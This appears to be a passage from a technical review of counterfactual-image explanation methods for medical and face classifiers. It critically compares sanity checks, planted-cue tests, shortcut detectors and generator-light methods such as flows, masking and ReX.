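An explanation of a classifier should change when the classifier does. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues applied this idea to heatmaps in a test called cascading randomisation. The test replaces the classifier's weights with random numbers one layer at a time, from the output to the input, and recomputes the heatmap after each layer. If the heatmap hardly changes, it depends little on what the classifier learned.

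Cohen and colleagues ran this check on the Latent Shift map and three heatmap methods, using 40 X-rays. They ranked each map's pixels by importance and correlated the ranks with those from the intact classifier. The Latent Shift map's correlation fell fastest as they randomised more of the network. Guided backpropagation still gave a very similar map after they had randomised a large part of it.

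Latent Shift's maps therefore depend on the classifier's weights, but the generator can still omit the classifier's cues and add other changes. Suppose the earlier X-ray, described by exposure, heart width and tube visibility, also has a fourth number for rib contrast. The generator never draws tubes and has only two latent coordinates, one that raises exposure and heart width together and one that raises rib contrast.

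| Classifier | Gradient (exposure, heart, tube, ribs) | Change in the image |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | (2, 0, 1, 0) | (2, 2, 0, 0) |
| Randomised | (−1, 0.5, 1, 2) | (−0.5, −0.5, 0, 2) |

The explanation passes the test because the image change looks completely different after randomisation. But neither picture shows the tube, and the heart still changes along with the exposure.

The speed at which the correlation falls is also a doubtful measure of quality. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) points out that an explanation can score well simply by containing random noise. Randomising the top layers leaves some of the network's activation statistics nearly unchanged, so an explanation with little noise should still partly resemble the original.

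Latent Shift's search for λ could add to the effect. A randomised classifier may hardly respond, so the search could run to its limit of −1,000 and distort the image.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls such checks necessary but not sufficient. It describes a second version, in which researchers train the classifier on shuffled labels and see whether the explanation changes.

*Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (Väth, Frühwald and colleagues, 2023) applied a related test to a diffusion method, trying to make counterfactual images for six trained classifiers and one with random weights. The share of images classified as the target class was between 45% and 99% for the trained classifiers and 0% for the random one, so the generator can't get the target class from just any network. However, a random network with a thousand possible classes may rarely output the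 requested one, whatever the image shows. Checking whether other trained classifiers recognise the target class in the images made for the random network would be more informative. If they did, the target class's features would have come from something other than the classifier under study.

### Changing one network at a time

With Latent Shift, a researcher can replace either the classifier or the autoencoder and keep the other. When two classifiers share an autoencoder, as in the earlier comparison on one enlarged heart, a small step from the same starting point gives image changes that differ by

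λJJᵀ(g₁ − g₂)

where g₁ and g₂ are the classifiers' pixel gradients and J is the decoder's Jacobian. A visible difference must therefore come from the classifiers, but the decoder also filters it. If only one classifier uses chest tubes and the decoder can't draw them, the two pictures may look the same. Similar pictures are therefore weak evidence that two classifiers use the same cues.

The reverse test keeps the classifier fixed and changes the generator. Cohen and colleagues did this by comparing bottleneck sizes, and found that the length of training also mattered. Late in training, the reconstructions kept improving while the maps' overlap with expert boxes fell. Cohen and colleagues suggest that learning small details at that stage makes it harder to control major features. Since the classifier didn't change, these differences came from the autoencoder.

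A change that appears with several generators is more likely to reflect the classifier's cues than a change that appears with only one. Agreement is weaker evidence if the generators were trained on the same images, because they may all have missed the same rare objects or linked the same attributes. A better test would use generators with different architectures, trained on images from different hospitals.

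A researcher using StylEx or a translator trained with a classifier loss can change the generator, but can't fairly use the same generator for several classifiers, because its training favoured one classifier's cues.

### Planting a cue and measuring the response

With an ordinary classifier, nobody knows which cues the explanation should show. Joshi et al. and Singla et al. therefore trained classifiers on biased data to plant a known cue, but a classifier trained this way may use the cue less than intended. *Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment* instead adds a cue directly to the classifier's formula.

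The paper's method, counterfactual alignment, uses Latent Shift to lower the score of one classifier, the base classifier f_b. It then runs a second classifier f₁ on the same images to see whether its score changes too. With z₀ as the latent vector of the original image and z_λ as the edited one, the measure is

relative change = [f₁(D(z_λ)) − f₁(D(z₀))] / [f_b(D(z_λ)) − f_b(D(z₀))]

If the base score falls from 0.9 to 0.3 and the second score from 0.8 to 0.5, the relative change is −0.3/−0.6 = 0.5. A value of 0 means that the second classifier's score didn't change, and a negative value means that it rose. The paper uses this measure rather than correlation, which can be high even when the second score barely moves. If the second score falls only from 0.50 to 0.49, but in step with the base score, the correlation is close to 1 while the relative change is about 0.02.

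All four scores come from images that the decoder produced. If the reconstruction loses a cue, that cue is missing both before and after the edit, so the relative change does not reveal the loss.

The face experiments used a VQ-GAN trained on two collections of portraits and 40 existing attribute classifiers. To plant a cue, the researchers added part of an eyebrow classifier's score to a smiling classifier:

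f_biased(x) = f_smiling(x) + 0.3 f_arched eyebrows(x)

In the example photograph, lowering the original smiling score left the eyebrows almost unchanged (a relative change of 0.01), while lowering the biased score changed them visibly (0.97).

This number means that the eyebrow score fell by 0.97 for every point that the combined score fell. It does not measure the strength of the planted cue. The eyebrow score has a weight of 0.3, so the eyebrows account for 0.29 of each one-point fall in the combined score and the smile for the other 0.71.

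A pixel search without a decoder missed the planted cue in the same classifier. The search covered the face with small swirls that changed the smiling score but not the eyebrow score.

Latent Shift revealed a planted cue, but this was an easy case. The VQ-GAN had learned from many faces with different eyebrows, and the network that measured the change was the one the researchers had added to the classifier. A cue that the decoder can't reproduce, such as a hospital marker in an X-ray, would be a harder test. One example is also too few to estimate how often the method misses a cue.

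### Can relative change detect a corrected bias?

The researchers also tested classifiers that others had trained to avoid shortcuts. In the Waterbirds task, the classifier has to separate waterbirds from land birds, but the background usually indicates which type it is. GroupDRO trains a classifier to do well on every combination of bird and background, including the rare ones. JTT trains twice, the second time giving more weight to the images the first classifier got wrong. FLAC discourages the classifier's internal features from encoding a sensitive attribute, here gender.

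The AUC in the table is measured on images that reverse the usual link, such as images of blond men. A classifier that relies on the shortcut should do badly on these.

| Task and suspected cue | Training | Relative change | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird, water background | Ordinary | 0.35 | 0.69 |
| Waterbird, water background | GroupDRO | 0.25 | 0.92 |
| Waterbird, water background | JTT | 0.42 | 0.65 |
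| Blond hair, male (first set-up) | Ordinary | −0.052 | 0.91 |
| Blond hair, male (first set-up) | GroupDRO | 0.025 | 0.95 |
| Blond hair, male (second set-up) | Without FLAC | −0.081 | 0.77 |
| Blond hair, male (second set-up) | FLAC | −0.039 | 0.93 |
| Blond hair, male (second set-up) | FLAC, twice as strong | −0.051 | 0.92 |

For Waterbirds, a lower relative change goes with a higher AUC. The paper's abstract lists JTT among the methods found to reduce shortcuts, but JTT had a higher relative change than ordinary training. Its lower AUC suggests that the measure was correct and that JTT failed in this case.

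The hair results are less encouraging. The classifier trained without FLAC had an AUC of only 0.77 on the reversed images, and training with FLAC raised this to 0.93, so the first classifier probably relied on gender quite heavily. Yet the first classifier's relative change was only −0.081. The VQ-GAN may darken hair without making the face look more masculine, in which case most of the reliance would not show in the counterfactual images. A relative change near zero is therefore weak evidence that a classifier ignores a cue.

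### Pointy noses and smiles

*Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment* attributes the link between pointy noses and smiles to the classifier. A small calculation shows how the decoder could have caused the link instead.

Let a be the gradient of the pointy-nose score with respect to the latent vector, and b the gradient of the smiling score. A small step along −a lowers the pointy-nose score and changes the smiling score by aᵀb/‖a‖² times as much. For a small step along −b, which lowers the smiling score, the pointy-nose score changes by aᵀb/‖b‖² times as much. Both gradients are computed through the decoder, so aᵀb can be positive even if the two classifiers use entirely different parts of the face.

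Suppose one score depends only on the nose and the other only on the mouth. The decoder has two latent coordinates. The first raises the pointy-nose score by 1 and the smiling score by 0.29 because the decoder moves the nose and mouth together. The second moves only the mouth and raises the smiling score by 3.8. Then a = (1, 0) and b = (0.29, 3.8), and the relative changes are:

- 0.29/1 = 0.29 for smiling, when the edit lowers the pointy-nose score
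- 0.29/14.5 = 0.02 for the pointy nose, when the edit lowers the smiling score

The paper reports these values in a matrix for held-out photographs, so an entangled decoder could produce both numbers without any shared cue. The difference between the two directions doesn't help identify the cause either, because aᵀb is the same in both.

The same matrix weakens the paper's claim that the classifier does not link gender with big noses, even though the labels do. Lowering the big-nose score left the male score unchanged, but lowering the male score changed the big-nose score by 0.24, nearly as much as the 0.29 for pointy noses and smiles.

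The face classifiers also share all their weights except those in the last layer. A faint pattern that disturbs the shared layers could change several scores at once, even if the nose and mouth look the same. The paper suggests training several classifiers for each attribute on different datasets to address a related problem, in which two classifiers use the same shortcut, and this would help here too. Repeating the experiment with another decoder would test the entanglement, and using photographs of the same people with and without a smile would avoid the decoder. The photographs would need careful matching, because smiling widens a real nose slightly.

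Mistaking the decoder's link for the classifier's can lead to a wrong correction. In an appendix, the researchers try to correct 12 classifiers by adding a multiple of the big-nose score to each and adjusting the multiple until the relative change is close to zero. For the male classifier, the relative change fell from 0.24 to 0.00. If the decoder had caused the original link, this correction would make the classifier depend on noses when it hadn't before.

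### Measuring the cue with a separate detector

Viewers can overlook a small change, and a classifier's score doesn't reveal which change occurred. Kumar, Fathi and colleagues (2023), in *Debiasing Counterfactuals In the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, therefore trained a separate network d to detect the suspected shortcut. Their Spurious Correlation Latching Score (SCLS) is the change in this detector's output between the original image x and the counterfactual image x_cf:

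SCLS = |d(x) − d(x_cf)|

The researchers tested the score on two sets of chest X-rays. In the first, they placed a black dot with a radius of 9 pixels at the centre of most images with pneumonia. In the second, real medical devices appeared much more often in X-rays with pleural effusion than in healthy ones. For each set, they trained one classifier in the ordinary way and one with GroupDRO, then trained a CycleGAN with a loss from each classifier.

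| Measure | Dot, ordinary | Dot, GroupDRO | Devices, ordinary | Devices, GroupDRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the original (SSIM, %) | 98.0 | 98.4 | 98.2 | 98.4 |
| Change in the classifier's output | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| SCLS | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.76 | 0.22 |

Most studies report measurements like those in the first two rows, which hardly distinguish the classifiers, whereas SCLS does distinguish them. The counterfactual images for the ordinary classifiers removed or added the shortcut, while those for the GroupDRO classifiers mostly left it unchanged and altered the lungs.

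Even if the classifier ignores dots, the discriminator rewards a translator for removing them from sick X-rays, because few healthy ones have dots. The paper states that 10% of the healthy images and 90% of the sick ones had a dot, although its image counts give 78% for the sick ones. The translator for the GroupDRO classifier still mostly kept the dots, so the classifier loss is probably why the other translator changed them. Each classifier had its own translator, so chance differences in training may have contributed, but the gap was large in both datasets.

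A high SCLS on its own is harder to interpret because the translator may be unable to redraw the shortcut, as with the pacemakers that vanished from counterfactual X-rays. The detector can also be wrong. Its AUC was 1.0 for dots but only 0.82 for devices, so its output for a single X-ray with a pacemaker is unreliable. It also needs labelled examples, so it can't detect a shortcut that nobody has identified.

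Even a perfect detector can't show that the shortcut changed the prediction, because the lungs may have changed in the same image. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (Bender, Kunz and colleagues, 2026) applies a stricter rule to a diffusion method, counting an edit as verified only if it flips the classifier's prediction and demonstrably changes the intended component of the image. Something else in the image could also have changed in a verified edit.

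The component's name may also be misleading. For a classifier of freight and passenger railway cars, the researchers found 40 verified flips along a component that an automatic method had named "tracks". The images showed that this component represented a central view down a receding track, not rails anywhere in the picture.

Hvilshøj and colleagues checked changed predictions with a second classifier, and Väth and colleagues use a committee of several. But the committee was trained on the same dataset as the classifier under study and may have learned the same shortcuts, so it can't be used to distinguish a shortcut from a legitimate feature.

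### Asking people to find the bias

Counterfactual images are meant to help people understand a classifier, so another test is whether people can identify the classifier's cues. Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, created artificial images for which they could check the answers. The images show two abstract animals made of eight blocks: Peeky, whose movable legs point inwards, and Stretchy, whose legs point outwards. The researchers also linked colour and block shape, but not background or posture, to the type of animal in the training images.

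A classifier trained on a biased dataset may not use the bias. The researchers therefore rendered pairs of images that differed in only one attribute and counted how often the classifier's prediction changed. This measured each attribute's effect without relying on the explanation method.

In the main study, 240 people watched training videos and then judged whether each of five attributes was relevant to the classifier. One group saw counterfactual images. A control group saw 50 ordinary images sorted by the classifier's score, a method that needs no generator. A third group saw highlighted regions representing automatically discovered concepts. After the researchers excluded people who had misunderstood the task, 192 participants remained. The table gives the share of correct answers for the first two groups.

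| Attribute | Correct answer | Predictions changed by this attribute alone | Sorted images | Counterfactual images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position | Relevant | 41.7% | 85.9% | 100% |
| Colour | Relevant | 7.1% | 59.2% | 82.3% |
| Block shape | Relevant | 3.9% | 93.0% | 90.3% |
| Background | Irrelevant | 2.6% | 95.8% | 79.0% |
| Posture | Irrelevant | 2.3–3.6% | 70.4% | 71.0% |
| All five | – | – | 80.8% | 84.5% |

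The overall difference between these two groups could easily be due to chance (p = 0.44). Counterfactual images helped people recognise the importance of leg position and colour, but made them more likely to believe that the background mattered. The group that saw concepts was right only 32% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

Zemni and colleagues showed that counterfactual images helped people find a planted flaw, but their control group didn't see images sorted by score. The results above suggest that this simple display might have reduced the difference between the groups.

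To find out why the background misled people, Sixt and colleagues trained an observer network on images without any planted bias and used it to measure the attributes in the counterfactual images. On scales of about 0 to 1, leg position changed by an average of 0.66, block shape by 0.62, colour by 0.44 and background by 0.045. In their written answers, 21 participants mentioned the background change, and 12 of them concluded it was relevant.

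Block shape changed more than colour, but colour had the larger effect on the classifier. The size of a visible change is therefore a poor guide to its importance, even when the change affects the classifier.

The study's classifier was an invertible network, which can turn its own internal features back into an image, so no separate generator could have added the background change. A GAN, which the study did not use, might add more such changes. Changing the background sometimes flipped a prediction, so it wasn't completely irrelevant, but the researchers classed it that way because the flips had no consistent direction.

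The participants had to sort a list of five attributes into relevant and irrelevant. Someone auditing a medical classifier has no such list and must first notice that a chest tube or an exposure change might be relevant.

### Checking the cue on real images

After seeing a possible cue in a counterfactual image, a researcher can test it without the generator. DeGrave and colleagues did this by swapping markers between real X-rays.

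For a diffuse cue like exposure, a researcher could darken the whole image by different amounts and plot the classifier's scores. Some cues are hard to edit by hand. Making bones look denser, for example, would also change the contrast with the surrounding tissue.

*Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* automates edits of this kind. For an image classified as healthy, it finds a similar image classified as diseased and a minimal set of pixels that is enough for that classification. It then shifts the pixels in a chosen region of the healthy image towards brightness values from that set until the prediction changes, trying a larger region if necessary. A clinician can choose the region to test whether a change there is enough to change the prediction.

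Since there is no generator, every changed pixel comes from a known operation. But the method transfers brightness values without their spatial arrangement, so a flipped prediction may show that the classifier reacts to an unusual bright patch, not to anything shaped like a tumour. The paper accepts this because its purpose is to expose the classifier's behaviour, whether or not the image is medically plausible. Making the same brightness change elsewhere in the scan would show whether location matters.

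If an edit is impractical, researchers can compare matched images instead. The ideal pair shows the same patient under the same conditions, with and without the cue. Such pairs are rare outside artificial datasets like the one with Peeky and Stretchy, so researchers usually compare groups. Kumar and colleagues found that GroupDRO classifiers did better than ordinary ones on sick patients without the shortcut and healthy patients with it. This comparison of real X-rays supports the SCLS result.

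The black-dot comparison is strong evidence because the researchers chose which images received a dot, but they didn't choose which patients had medical devices. Patients with pleural effusion but no device may have a milder form that is harder to detect, which would lower the classifier's accuracy even if it ignored devices. Matching patients by severity, age and X-ray position would reduce this problem, if the dataset records these details.

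### The tests against the two errors

| Test | A cue missing from the pictures | A change that the classifier ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Randomise the classifier's layers | Not detected | Detected only if the pictures barely depend on the classifier |
| Keep the generator, change the classifier | Not detected if the generator can't draw the cue | Suspected if the same change appears for unrelated classifiers |
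| Keep the classifier, change the generator | Detected if another generator can draw the cue | Suspected if the change appears with only one generator |
| Plant a cue and compute relative change | Detected for the planted cue, but not for others | Not separated from entanglement in the decoder |
| Measure the cue with a detector | Detected only if other evidence shows that the classifier uses it | Shows that the cue changed, not that it affected the score |
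| Ask people to find a planted bias | Detected if people fail to name the bias | Detected if people name an attribute known to be irrelevant |
| Edit or match real images | Detected if someone thinks to test the cue | Detected if changing the cue alone leaves the score the same |

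## Methods that give the generator less influence

A researcher can choose a method that gives the generator less influence, rather than test afterwards which network caused a change. Recent methods do this by reconstructing the original image exactly, limiting where edits can occur, deriving edits from the classifier's features, or using no generator.

### Redrawing the image exactly

A normalising flow is a generator made entirely of reversible steps, so it can encode an image x as a latent vector z = g⁻¹(x) and recover x exactly from z. Dombrowski and colleagues encode an image this way, follow the classifier's gradient through latent space until its confidence in the target class reaches 99%, and decode the result to get the counterfactual image. The reconstruction gap is zero, so a chest tube or a hospital marker is still in the picture when the edit begins. A GAN does not guarantee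 exact reconstruction. When the same researchers used one on portraits, it failed to redraw an arm properly and altered detailed backgrounds, which changed even more during the edit.

The flow still influences the edit. As with Latent Shift, a small step changes the image by λJJᵀg, where g is the classifier's pixel gradient and J is the generator's Jacobian. In the simplest case, the images follow a normal distribution with covariance matrix Σ, and a perfectly trained linear flow maps standard normal latent vectors to this distribution. Then JJᵀ = Σ, so the image changes by λΣg.

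Suppose the X-ray is described by exposure, heart width and tube visibility, with g = (2, 0, 1). Exposure and heart width each have a variance of 1, their correlation is 0.8, and tubes are so rare that their visibility has a variance of 0.01. Then Σg = (2, 1.6, 0.01), so the edit widens the heart although the classifier ignores it, and barely changes the tube although the classifier uses it. Exact reconstruction prevents cues from disappearing before the edit, but it doesn't prevent either error during the edit. One advantage of the flow over an ordinary autoencoder is that its weighting comes from the data, not from how training happened to scale the latent coordinates.

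The same weighting suppresses adversarial noise, and tests by Dombrowski and colleagues confirm this. In one, they edited video frames of a shopping mall to raise a network's count of pedestrians. Direct changes to the pixels raised the count without adding people, and did not mislead a second network. Edits made with the flow added pedestrians that both networks counted. For chest X-rays, the flow's edits mostly brightened the centre of the image, which made the heart look larger. Their average pixel distance from the original was 13.7, compared with 1.6 for direct pixel changes, according to the group's preprint. The flow's changes are thus larger and easier to recognise, but these tests don't show whether heart size affects the classifier.

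The study does not compare flows and GANs numerically. It compares the method with three others, but runs all of them on the same flow. One of these, originally designed for a GAN, took a median of 15 minutes per image and failed on 62 of 500, partly because a flow's latent space has as many dimensions as the image. Every layer of the flow is equally large, which takes a lot of memory. For faces of 1024 by 1024 pixels, the researchers used a StyleGAN instead and gave up exact reconstruction.

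### Moving between predicted classes

Flow matching trains a reversible generator with less compute. For a random noise vector z₀ and a data vector z₁, a network learns to predict the velocity z₁ − z₀ at points on the straight line between them. Following the learned velocities turns noise into data, and the process can be run in reverse.

Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *LeapFactual*, apply this in the latent space of an existing VAE or GAN, and give the velocity network the classifier's predicted class as an extra input. The method has four steps:

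1. Find the latent vector for the image.
2. Follow the flow backwards with the currently predicted class as input. This should remove the features of that class and keep everything else.
3. Follow the flow forwards with the target class as input, which adds the features of that class.
4. Generate the image, classify it, and repeat with small steps until the prediction changes.

Suppose the latent vectors have one coordinate, centred on −2 for class A and on 2 for class B. An image of class A at −1.5 is 0.5 above the centre of A. One full step of 4, the distance between the centres, takes it to 2.5, which is 0.5 above the centre of B. With smaller steps that end when the classifier predicts B, the image moves only part of the way, perhaps to 0.5.

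LeapFactual needs only the classifier's predictions, not its gradient, so it could even explain the judgements of human annotators. But the flow learns every difference between images predicted as A and images predicted as B, including differences that don't affect the classifier's predictions. A translator trained on the dataset's labels has the same problem, although LeapFactual at least learns from the classifier's predictions.

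On handwritten digits, the classifier assigned the target class to 98.7% of LeapFactual's images, compared with 94.2% for a VAE that takes the class as an input and 82.8% for a gradient search through a VAE. The comparison included no GAN. The researchers also measured changes in the digits' shape relative to the VAE's reconstruction, so the measurements exclude detail lost in reconstruction.

In another experiment, LeapFactual edited faces that StyleGAN3 had generated, and flipped up to 99.3% of the predictions. StyleGAN3 also generated every edited image, so the edits could show only what it can generate. Training the flow took about 22 hours on one graphics processor. A different classifier would make different predictions, so it would need a new flow but not a new GAN.

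An optional stage, called injection, keeps adding features of the target class after the prediction has flipped. Cao and colleagues tested it on a classifier of galaxy shapes trained on only a fifth of the available images. Without injection, the classifier assigned the target class to 98% of the edited images, but a stronger classifier trained on all the data gave the same label to only 47%. With injection, the stronger classifier gave the same label to 82%, but the edited images were less similar to the originals.

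The researchers call the injected images more reliable, and adding them to the weak classifier's training data raised its accuracy from 81.1% to 82.4%. But injection makes the images worse for explaining the weak classifier. An image that changes the weak classifier's prediction but not the stronger one's may reveal a mistake that only the weak classifier makes, and injection tends to replace such an image with a typical galaxy of the target class.

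### Changing one recorded property

Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, use flow matching to answer the narrower question of how an X-ray would look if one listed property changed. Their model, RadCF, receives a list of properties for each X-ray: the beam direction, the patient's sex and age, whether there is a pleural effusion and, for one dataset, whether a medical device is present. RadCF encodes the X-ray, follows the flow back to noise using the true list, changes one entry, and follows the flow forwards again using the changed list. The noise vector stays the same because it should hold everything about the patient that the list leaves out.

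The classifier under study isn't used to generate these images, so researchers can test several classifiers on the same pair of X-rays. If only the device entry changes and a classifier's score for effusion rises, the classifier probably relies on devices. Xing and colleagues report that RadCF's images can be used to detect shortcut learning in a chest X-ray classifier and to help reduce it. The method can test only recorded properties, a limit it shares with the causal graph in ImageCFGen.

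Such a test also requires the other properties to stay the same. When the researchers changed the beam direction, separate classifiers detected the requested direction in 99.6% of the images and the original sex in 94.8%, but the original effusion status in only 72.6%. A diffusion model and a flow that works directly on pixels preserved effusion status slightly better, at about 76%. None of the methods in this comparison was a GAN. Some of the mismatches are probably errors by the checking classifier. If the rest are real changes in effusion status, changing the beam direction could change an effusion classifier's score even if that classifier ignores beam direction.

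RadCF's flow is reversible only in latent space. Xing and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot recover detail the encoder loses, so a small marker can still disappear from both versions of an X-ray.

### Copying the pixels outside the edit

Zeng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAR*, prevent unwanted changes by restoring the original pixels outside a selected region. Their method adds some noise to the image's latent vector and lets a flow remove it, while the classifier's gradient steers the result towards the target class. At each step, a Grad-CAM heatmap selects the region the edit may change. With M equal to 1 inside the region and 0 outside, the final image is

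x_cf = M · x_generated + (1 − M) · x_original

The generator has no influence on the final image outside the region selected from the heatmap, so nothing there is lost in reconstruction. But the edit can change only the cues inside that region. For smiles, CLEAR selects the top 5% of pixels in the heatmap, keeps only the largest connected area and widens it slightly. A single region this small could not show a change in exposure across a whole X-ray, or changes to both a marker in the corner and a separate patch of lung.

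Inside the region, CLEAR gives the generator further influence by weakening the part of the classifier's gradient that opposes the flow. It removes half of this part when the cosine between the two directions is −0.25, and all of it at −0.5 or below. This keeps the picture realistic, but it could also block a cue that the classifier uses but that is unlikely under the flow.

Zeng and colleagues used celebrity faces to compare CLEAR with older methods, including STEEX, which uses a GAN. DiME and MaskDiME use diffusion models, and MaskDiME also restricts the edit to a region of the image. The table shows the average number of facial attributes that changed.

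| Method | Generator | Smile edits | Age edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| STEEX | GAN | 5.27 | 5.63 |
| DiME | Diffusion | 2.63 | 2.10 |
| MaskDiME | Diffusion, restricted region | 1.41 | 1.82 |
| CLEAR | Latent flow, restricted region | 1.30 | 1.38 |

CLEAR changed far fewer attributes than the GAN method. Comparing DiME with MaskDiME suggests that restricting the edited region explains part of this gap, especially for smiles. A GAN method could restrict the region in the same way.

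### Reflecting the classifier's features

In most image classifiers, a large network F turns the image into a feature vector, and a final linear layer turns the features into scores. *Looking in the Mirror* (Chowdhury, Phan and colleagues, 2025) chooses the counterfactual in this feature space before a generator renders it as an image.

Let w be the target class's weights minus the original class's weights, and b the same difference for the offsets. The two classes have equal scores where wᵀz + b = 0. This boundary acts as a mirror, and the method moves the image's features z straight towards it:

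z_k = z − 2k(wᵀz + b) w/‖w‖²

At k = 0.5 the features reach the boundary, and at k = 1 they reach their mirror image across it, where the two classes have swapped scores. (The printed formula divides by ‖w‖ only once, so this holds only if w has length 1.) For example, if w = (3, 4), b = 0 and z = (−1, −0.5), the score difference is −5, and the mirror image is (0.2, 1.1), with a difference of 5.

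The direction comes entirely from the classifier and follows the shortest route to the other class in its feature space. The classifier also replaces the separate encoder, so the features contain everything its last layer uses.

A generator still has to turn z_k into an image. It is trained with a discriminator, a reconstruction loss and a classifier loss like the one in StylEx. Another loss compares F's output for the generated image with z_k. This is stricter than checking only the class scores, but many different images can have nearly the same features, so the generator uses what it learned in training to fill in the information that F discarded.

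Chowdhury and colleagues also found that, with an ordinary loss for staying close to the original, their generator learned to produce images that looked like the original but contained imperceptible noise that changed the classification. This is more direct evidence that a generator trained with a discriminator and a classifier loss can learn adversarial patterns than the studies of image-by-image searches provide. However, they observed this while developing their method, and it doesn't show how often StylEx or GANterfactual do the same.

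One remedy for nearly invisible edits is a loss that ties distances between pictures to distances between their features. If the feature vector z_k is twice as far from the features of a real target image as from those of the original, the generated picture should also be twice as far from the target image as from the original. The loss therefore penalizes an edit that changes the features but barely changes the picture. The generator could still satisfy the loss with a visible change and flip the prediction with a separate, faint pattern.

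The researchers report that their method had higher validity than existing methods on four datasets, meaning that the classifier assigned more of its images to the target class. As with translators, this is weak evidence of faithfulness, because the training rewards validity.

### Editing without a generator

*Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* criticizes methods with a generator for explaining one black box with another. Its method first runs ReX on images that the classifier labels as diseased. ReX divides an image into four parts, covers different combinations of them with a constant value, and checks when the classifier still gives the same diagnosis. It divides the important parts further, repeats the process from other random divisions, and ranks the pixels. It then extracts a small set of pixels that is enough for the diagnosis when everything else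 is covered.

To explain an image that the classifier labels as healthy, the method takes the extracted set from the most similar diseased image. It then shifts the pixel values of a patch in the healthy image towards those of the set until the prediction flips. By default, the patch is in the same position as the set was in the diseased image. Afterwards, the method can smooth the patch's edges. The printed algorithm doesn't run the classifier again after smoothing, so a user should check that the final image still flips the prediction.

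The paper tests the method on 560 slices of brain scans and 277 photographs of skin lesions that the classifiers had labelled negative. Some of these labels were wrong. For one scan that contained a tumour, the method shows a small change that would have led the classifier to detect a tumour. Seeing this change could help a doctor investigate the error.

The abstract reports that these counterfactual images stay closer to the originals than those from generative methods, and the baselines include GANterfactual. Much of this advantage may come from leaving most pixels untouched, whereas a generator redraws the whole image. Closeness doesn't guarantee that an explanation is readable, since adversarial examples are also very close to the originals.

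The method has no generator, so it can't widen the heart merely because heart width and exposure were correlated in the training images. But its images lack realism, and it can't make most kinds of change. It can brighten or darken a patch, but it can't redraw the heart with a wider outline, move the shoulders or replace one letter with another, because it doesn't copy how the pixels are arranged. It also works only from healthy to diseased, so it can't show what would happen if a tumour disappeared.

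The result still depends partly on how ReX covers the image. ReX replaces parts of the image with a constant value, usually 0, and the classifier may never have seen such images in training. If the classifier responds to the covering itself, ReX may select the wrong pixels, and the edit will then use the wrong values.
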